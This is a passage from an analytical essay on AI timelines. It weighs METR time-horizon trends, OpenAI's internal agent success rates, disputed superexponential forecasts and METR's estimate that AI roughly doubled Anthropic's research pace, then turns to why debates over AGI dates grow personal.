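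METR's finding of similar progress on messier tasks addresses only part of this. Todd acknowledges that none of METR's original tasks was as messy as doing novel research, but METR's November update included some that were closer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show a gap in late 2026 but not how fast it is closing, because METR has no comparable results for earlier models.

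### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence about real work comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often AI agents succeeded at the tasks the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out the cases it couldn't settle. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A second edition, published in November, gives success rates for agents working on their own.

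| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The technology writer Ramez Naam compared this evidence with the benchmark trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's 80% horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

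OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range) and fit METR's curve to them, we get:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

This fit matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. But the difference between the two rows probably matters. Naam's claim of slow growth seems right at 80% reliability and wrong at 50%, where OpenAI's horizon has grown nearly as fast as METR's. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones.

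Naam's 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in OpenAI's favour, because researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes the agent's tools break. METR removes most such problems from its own tasks, so the adjustment makes the comparison fairer. If one task in ten was bound to fail because of such problems, the rough fit gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16.

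A bigger problem is that the two sources measure human time differently. METR's times are for someone new to the project, and a person who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Naam accounts for this and replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. Still, if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the full tenfold correction would cut the gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.3, which is less than two doublings of METR's horizon.

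OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures exaggerate progress if researchers have learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, but understate it if they now hand over harder problems.

Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. The rate for writing the code that serves models to users was only 25%, which is surprising because coding is supposed to be AI's strongest skill. The low rate suggests that an unfamiliar,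 interconnected codebase is much harder for AI than a self-contained programming task.

### From a horizon to a date

These differences matter because forecasters turn horizons into dates. Suppose a milestone requires an AI that can do a month of work, or 167 hours, with 80% reliability. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take about 5.8 doublings (log₂(167/3.1)), or 23 months at four months per doubling. Using Naam's starting value of 4 hours would bring the date forward by only six weeks. Starting instead from his 16 minutes in October 2026 would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months. On these assumptions, changing only the starting measure moves the date from spring 2028 to late 2029.

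The right starting value depends on who would need a month to do the milestone task. METR's is appropriate if that person is a skilled newcomer, and Naam's if they already know the project. An AI that replaced a company's engineers would have to do work that takes a month for someone who already knows the project.

A four-month doubling time for the 80% horizon is reasonable on benchmarks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's own estimate. Naam says each doubling of the horizon has accompanied a rise of about five points, so these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 and 4.3 months, respectively. But the index is an average of benchmarks, so it can't show that AI is improving as quickly at real work. If OpenAI's 80%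 horizon kept doubling only every 18 months, it would not reach a work-month until about 2040.

The time horizon needed for a superhuman coder is just as uncertain. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland thought it was ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The longer horizon is 80 times the shorter one, so reaching it would take about 25 months more if horizons double every four months.

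### Growth that speeds up

The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, but an AI that matched people at everything should be able to do tasks of any length. So if AGI does arrive, doublings will probably get shorter at some point. *AI 2027*'s forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then

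time for n doublings = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With T at four months, METR's 3.1 hours would reach a work-month in 18 months instead of 23.

| 80% horizon at the start | Time per doubling | Date of a work-month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | November 2027 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 4 months | November 2029 |
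| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | November 2028 |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 18 months | About 2040 |

A computational physicist who examined the *AI 2027* code in 2025 thought this curve was badly flawed. As the number of doublings grows, their total time approaches 10T but never exceeds it, so the curve goes to infinity on a fixed date. If T is four months, that happens after 40 months, whether the horizon starts at three hours or one second. The original forecast started from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and the formula gave a complex number when the physicist entered 2030. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

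The physicist accepted that such a formula could be a fair approximation over a short period, but saw little reason to choose it. The forecasters thought that each doubling might require fewer new skills, making the step from a week to a year about half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. The physicist suspected the opposite, because training data includes many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters also argued that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. If so, the earlier models were finished longer before release than the charts suggest, and the true growth was slower. The original code used exactly 10% in every simulation, although the result depends heavily on that number.

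Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with much of its reasoning about method, but he dropped the argument about release dates, and his next version of the model allowed the 10% to vary. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses". One is that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. They expect their preferred measure, coding uplift, to speed up too, but think this matters much less for forecasts based on it.

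The data don't settle the argument. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 also looked bad for the superexponential curve, which predicted 4 hours by the end of that year. A commenter on tdo's post couldn't see how any model would manage an eightfold increase by then. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview came close to 4 hours the following spring. The curve's prediction was several months early, but the commenter's doubts about the pace also look too strong.

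### Productivity

If rising horizons reflect useful ability, they should eventually make people more productive. METR tested this in early 2025 by randomly choosing which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up study found the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues cite. Between the two studies, the 50% horizon rose several-fold, while programmers' output improved by far less.

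OpenAI's staff report larger gains. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people produces as much as the full team without them, agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. But the answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and METR's first study showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

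Measures of activity are more objective but harder to interpret. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But it also had much more computing power by then, and it expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of researchers' time as AI automates the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents have cut the time researchers take to test experimental tools from several days to one. However, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

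The sceptic from the Effective Altruism Forum proposed judging AI by the profit customers make from using it to replace labour, not by the revenue of the companies that sell it. That would count the time people spend correcting its work, which task success rates leave out. AI companies also use their own models, and Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

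## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to bring AGI by 2029?

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google had come to a very different conclusion about itself, but both findings can be right because they concern different companies. Only one company needs to reach AGI by 2029, so the Anthropic result matters even if no other company has sped up yet.

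### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner. This loop doesn't have to run away, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one tends to take more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the next gain grows harder:

time for the next gain = time for the last gain × (growth in difficulty / growth in research speed)

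Suppose a company takes six months to make one gain of a given size, and each gain makes its research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many more gains it would make in the 25 months from December 2026 to the start of 2029.

| Work for each gain, compared with the last | Time for each gain, compared with the last | Gains before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times | 110% | 3.7 |
| 1.5 times | 100% | 4.2 |
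| 1.35 times | 90% | 5.1 |
| 1.2 times | 80% | 8.0 |
| 1.125 times | 75% | No limit |

These numbers are invented, and in the last row the company would hit some physical limit long before the formula reached infinity. But they show that a loop can sustain itself and still make little difference by 2029. If each gain takes 90% as long as the last, the company makes only about one more gain by then than it would at a steady pace. The explosive scenarios require a much stronger loop.

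"Research speed" here means the speed of the whole process, including the wait for experiments. Companies also buy more chips and hire more people every year, which can keep progress steady even when the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is too weak to sustain itself. In the extreme case, better software alone drives runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a "software-only singularity".

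The evidence from Anthropic is mainly about how much faster research has become. It includes little about how quickly research is getting harder, which is the other half of the condition.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code statistics and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz quotes their report at length on thezvi.

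Their main measurement was Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

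The estimate depends partly on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz says that with only the released models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The distinction matters for 2029 because a faster trend, unlike a single jump, adds extra progress every month.

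METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

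Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR's staff still disagreed after seeing it.

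There are better reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared its data with the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that the company had understated the acceleration.

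### Twelvefold productivity and doubled progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. It seems odd that people could work 12 times faster while their company's progress only doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two numbers can be compatible. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. Her reasoning starts from the doubled progress and works back to the researchers:

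1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Better software requires experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two are equally important and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, researchers have to work at the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times as fast.
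3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, researchers need a larger speed-up just to keep the new pace, perhaps about 10.

Cotra uses "10 times" to mean that each researcher gets ten days to work for every day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

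If software and training compute contributed equally to past progress, her first two steps reduce to a short formula:

pace of progress = (1 + √speed-up of researchers) / 2

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The dwindling supply of easy ideas would lower the last figure to around 2, which is what METR estimated. Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to what the staff reported.

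The match is less impressive across METR's full range. An overall pace of 1.3 corresponds to researchers working 2.6 times as fast, and a pace of 3 to 25 times as fast, so almost any answer from the staff would have fallen between those figures. Infobae says METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers.

METR (2026) raised the same doubts in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the employee survey provided little evidence, for reasons including the sample size, the wording, and the general difficulty of judging one's own productivity accurately.

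The amount of code Anthropic produces gives a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's work, AI helped with nothing else, and the two kinds of work are equally important in the sense Cotra uses. Researchers would then have been working about √8, or 2.8, times as fast, and overall progress would have been about 1.3 times as fast. AI tends to write longer code for the same function, which inflates this estimate, but it probably also helps with reading, planning and analysis, which the estimate leaves out. The estimate still suggests that AI was making a real difference by the spring, though a smaller one than employees thought.

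### From a faster pace to a date

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a new forecast in response to METR's report. Lifland and colleagues separated AI's contribution from the rest and estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of an overall acceleration of 1.9, it adds about 0.7 (80% of 0.9) to the old rate of 1, which gives 1.7. (Calculating AI's share as 1.9 to the power 0.8 also gives 1.7.) With the same 80% and METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI's contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.6.

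Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that fast by November 2026. The pace was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
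| Extend the speed-up that employees report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

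Rows with two dates show the forecast under two different assumptions. The research taste dates depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty about the model's parameters. The index points dates depend on whether they believe the employees' reports or assume that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

The methods based on taste, employees' reports and Anthropic's automation graph all leave out further acceleration, so their dates could be too late. The full model's date is so early partly because it includes that acceleration, and partly because its surviving runs tend to start with AI whose research taste already matches the median researcher's. Adding the condition that AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May moves the model's date later, because it implies slower growth.

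The February 2027 date deserves the least weight because the forecasters got it by discarding almost every run of their model and keeping the few that matched METR's estimate. The model had given less than a 4% chance to what now seems to have happened. The few matching runs may be right, or the model may be wrong in a way that affects every run. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but came to no strong conclusion.

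The other dates agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Employees' reports, the index and the automation graph all come from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates move later together. The group's new forecasts put SAR in 2027 and perhaps TED-AI by the end of that year. This is a large change even for Kokotajlo, who gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 before METR's report came out.

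Benjamin Todd got a similar date from the automation graph alone. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Cotra's own naive extrapolation is even faster, giving superintelligence within a year if the speed-up keeps compounding. She presents this as what follows from a simple assumption, which is the feedback condition itself. METR's estimate of the pace over one year can't show whether the next gain will speed up research enough to make up for the effort it takes.

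Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, gives a less mechanical argument. In his November interview with Patel, which thezvi quotes, he said that AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind over the previous two months, as had evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled in 6–12 months "even including the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks".

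In his second Hinton Lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he used mathematics to argue that a field can change very quickly once AI becomes good enough at it. He said AI had helped produce more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are also putting much more effort into automating it.

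In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He adds that no quantitative model or reference class supports a particular number, so any probability is subjective. That includes his own estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

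Anthropic may have accelerated partly because it was catching up. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found, without using AI to do its research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks much of the acceleration came from catching up. METR itself notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5.

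OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its internal index has been rising only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's index, far short of a doubling. The comparison is rough because the two organisations compile their indices separately, and it doesn't rule out an acceleration that only Anthropic has achieved. Catching up can't continue indefinitely, because a company that reaches the front has nobody left to copy.

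Naam also describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the rest came from AI. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Unlike outside economists, METR had figures for some of these inputs, but readers can't see how it used them.

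A forecaster's dates depend heavily on how she explains the acceleration. If AI causes 80% of it, AI contributes a factor of 1.7, but if AI causes only 30%, it contributes a factor of less than 1.3. More spending could keep speeding up progress for a while, but only as long as the company can raise the money, and spending doesn't grow automatically as the models improve.

A slower feedback loop runs through revenue, since better models earn more money, which the company can spend on chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated in May that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Each company's growth was fairly steady, however. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped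 up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A combined index of AI progress could likewise accelerate even if each of its components grew steadily. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

A third doubt, which METR raises itself, is that the AECI could overestimate the acceleration because it consists of benchmarks with easily checked answers. METR also says its estimate could be too cautious, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

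Together, these objections make 1.7 look more like a reasonable upper-middle estimate than a central one, especially for the industry as a whole, though none of them rules out that AI is speeding up research.

### What could stop it from compounding

Cotra's square-root rule already includes a limit from computing power. Researchers would have to work four times as fast as they do now to double the pace of software progress again with the same computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's staff are right that they are 12 times as productive, they would have to become 48 times as productive, and overall progress would then be about four times its old pace. Christiano thinks ten years of progress could happen in one, which by the same formula requires researchers to work about 360 times as fast. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance to ten years of progress in six months, which requires them to work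 about 1,500 times as fast. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the real requirements are higher.

Such numbers are conceivable if AI systems do the research themselves, because a company could run very many of them at high speed. If AI remains an assistant, they are far out of reach, because researchers can't read, judge and approve work 360 times as fast. The forecasts that put AGI well before 2029 therefore depend on AI replacing researchers, but METR found only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

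The rule could also give too high an estimate. It assumes that researchers' effort can partly substitute for experiments, so more thought can always make up for running fewer of them. But if some ideas work only at large scale, researchers can't tell which ones without running large experiments, and at some point faster thinking stops helping. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

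METR's own experiment on autonomous research had a modest result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

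People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. METR stresses that this cost is very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but that many were unoriginal. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are newer and may do better. Even so, the older models in the experiment did worst where people had already found the easy improvements, which is when the feedback condition is hardest to meet.

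Reports from other companies are mixed. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI was already making training and releases faster. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the safety report Google published the same month, unless the improvements were still too small or too scattered to speed up the whole process. The same post says that OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The rating describes what the model can do, so OpenAI's research could still be moving at its old pace.

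OpenAI also published more useful evidence that month. According to thezvi, it released figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on employees' opinions or on which benchmarks a company includes, but it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

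### Four years of progress in 25 months

If the acceleration is real but doesn't compound, then at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the 25 months before 2029 would contain about four years of progress at the old rate. The total would be less than three years at METR's lower figure of 1.3, and just over six at 3.

On some forecasters' estimates, doubling the pace of AI progress could be enough to bring AGI by 2029. Christiano said in his second lecture that if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything in four years, or around the end of 2030. If progress ran steadily at twice that pace, they would arrive near the end of 2028, almost exactly at the deadline. Someone who starts from his estimate can therefore think AGI by 2029 is about as likely as not without expecting an intelligence explosion.

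If a forecaster thinks AGI is ten years away at the old rate of progress, progress would have to average almost five times that rate for AGI to arrive by 2029. By Cotra's formula, researchers would have to work more than 70 times as fast on average, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The forecaster should expect AGI by 2029 only if she thinks AI will take over the research quite early in the period.

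Both calculations assume the remaining work is more of what the index measures. If AGI requires ideas that nobody has had, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, doubling how fast Anthropic's models gain benchmark points might not bring those ideas any closer. AI that speeds up all of a researcher's work would presumably help with them too, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and nobody can specify a missing idea in advance.

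## What makes timeline debates unpleasant

Arguments about when AGI will arrive often turn personal. Most of what we know about why comes from participants' forum threads, essays and interviews, so we can learn what can go wrong but not how often it does. People who found the debates unbearable have presumably stopped posting, so their accounts are probably underrepresented. The closest thing to systematic data is a survey in which 91 people said whose forecasts they borrow.

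### Judging the group

The sceptic who predicted in an April 2025 post that there would be no AGI by 2030 also described their opponents' community as insular and intolerant of dissent, and said its members were hyping each other up with ever shorter timelines.

The sceptic had listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, as each scoring 0.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One commenter called this "somewhat disingenuous", because the leaderboard gave GPT-4.5 0.8% and o3-mini 1.5%, and most of the others were older models without reasoning training. The sceptic replied that the numbers came from a recent blog post and that the word "disingenuous" was needlessly hostile. Someone checked the blog post and found only two of the seven zeros, both with notes on how the model had been run. The sceptic took this as an accusation of deliberate deception. An opponent answered that the paragraph about the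 insular community was hostile too, and "somewhat triggering, even".

Both sides had a point. Seven zeros look like more evidence than two, and nobody expected GPT-2 to solve the puzzles. But the sceptic had also written that newer models scored above zero, so the list didn't hide the improvement. Test scores couldn't disprove the charge that the sceptic was acting in bad faith, or the charge that the community was insular.

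The quarrel also drew attention away from a better argument. The commenter who used the word "disingenuous" also warned, correctly, that models might soon master the puzzles. The sceptic replied that the designers wanted AI to solve them within a few years anyway, and much of the later discussion was about the zeros.

It can be reasonable to judge a group, because agreement among its members is weaker evidence if the group punishes dissent. But an insular group can still be right about the date. In another thread, a sceptic argued that people had been far too polite about how badly effective altruists reason about AGI. Someone moved the discussion from manners to a more useful disagreement by asking which view was supposed to be crazy. They defended the belief that AI will matter enormously, but agreed that people are often overconfident about how to influence it.

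### Reasons nobody can inspect

In 2024 Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, complained on LessWrong that people who expected AGI very soon often gave reasons such as "I've thought about this a lot". That may well be true, but a listener can evaluate it only by judging the speaker.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had the same trouble. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he says he often asks people to spell out their reasoning and mostly fails to get an answer, so he tried to reconstruct it. AI keeps succeeding at new tasks. It may still be bad at truly novel ones, but current research will soon fix that, because the list of successes keeps growing. He thinks this leaves out a premise, which could be any of these:

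- The tasks that AI masters have been getting steadily more novel, and this will continue.
- AI doesn't need to be creative, because it can help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years.
- AI is already fully creative.

Each of these needs different evidence, so a critic who guesses wrong will end up refuting something the other person doesn't believe. Benson-Tilsen is plainly frustrated. He demands a justification in capital letters and calls one version of the opposing view "idiotic", though he says Demski doesn't hold that version.

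Some people deliberately withhold the reasons for their timelines. In a 2019 essay, Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety, described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build it sooner. Her colleague admired this as a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Commenters replied that physicists had good reason to keep secret whether nuclear weapons were possible, and that explaining why an idea is dangerous can give the idea away.

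People may be keeping their reasons secret, but listeners who assume those reasons must be good can make serious mistakes. One commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle. The US government's claim that it would save money was implausible, so Soviet planners inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was.

The most important recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it, though METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

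Readers who can't check the evidence naturally look at who produced it. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that one of METR's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Such an offer would now require that person to withdraw. METR had disclosed in May that some of its people are close friends or partners of people who work at AI companies. But it takes no money from those companies, and none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time. These ties don't show that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is wrong. Missing evidence does directly harm accuracy, because outsiders can't find errors in an argument they haven't seen.

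### Borrowed opinions

Many people who give a date for AGI got it from someone else. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction had formed their own view, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. If people then treat each other's dates as independent evidence, they become overconfident.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She meets three people who expect it, and trusts each one's judgement enough to double the odds. If they reached their views independently, the odds rise eightfold and her forecast becomes 67%. If all three are repeating the same podcast, the odds only double and her forecast should be 33%.

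For averages, there is a standard formula:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people, all equally reliable, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is 0.5, ten people are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and 91 people to about 2.0, so the additional 81 add almost nothing.

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people whose timelines they relied on most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The results were broadly the same when Clarke gave first choices more weight than second and third ones. He also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended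 on similar assumptions.

The answer "myself" is hard to interpret. Anyone could take the survey, and people may disagree about how much they need to check a borrowed opinion before it counts as their own. One commenter suspected that respondents exaggerated their independence, even anonymously, because they didn't like to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own. Another, in the LessWrong discussion *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, admitted that even their apparently independent views owed a lot to Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years. The commenter would have given both forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

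This kind of borrowing can spread a single mistake widely. Cotra's 2020 model greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, so everyone who relied on it in 2022 shared the error, and their agreement didn't make the forecast more reliable. Someone with no time to study AI should probably still adopt a specialist's forecast, but others shouldn't count hers as a second independent forecast.

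People dislike being told that their opinions are second-hand. In one thread, Benson-Tilsen claimed that many people who expect AGI soon can only repeat sentences that others came up with. A participant answered that most of his ideas about timelines did come from others, but that he had thought about them and judged them true. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this participant "in particular" had thought about them well enough. Others said that borrowing ideas is normal in a fast-growing field, where few people have time to build their own models, and that most hard-to-verify beliefs rest on little more than general impressions. Benson-Tilsen replied that experience corrects people in everyday matters, as when they leave wet clothes in a heap a few times and learn about mould, but that nobody has had this kind of correction about AGI.

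His general point is sound, and it applies as much to sceptics who borrow a date of 2060 as to people who borrow 2028. But when it is aimed at one person, it is nearly impossible to answer, because any argument that person gives could also be borrowed.

### Suspected motives

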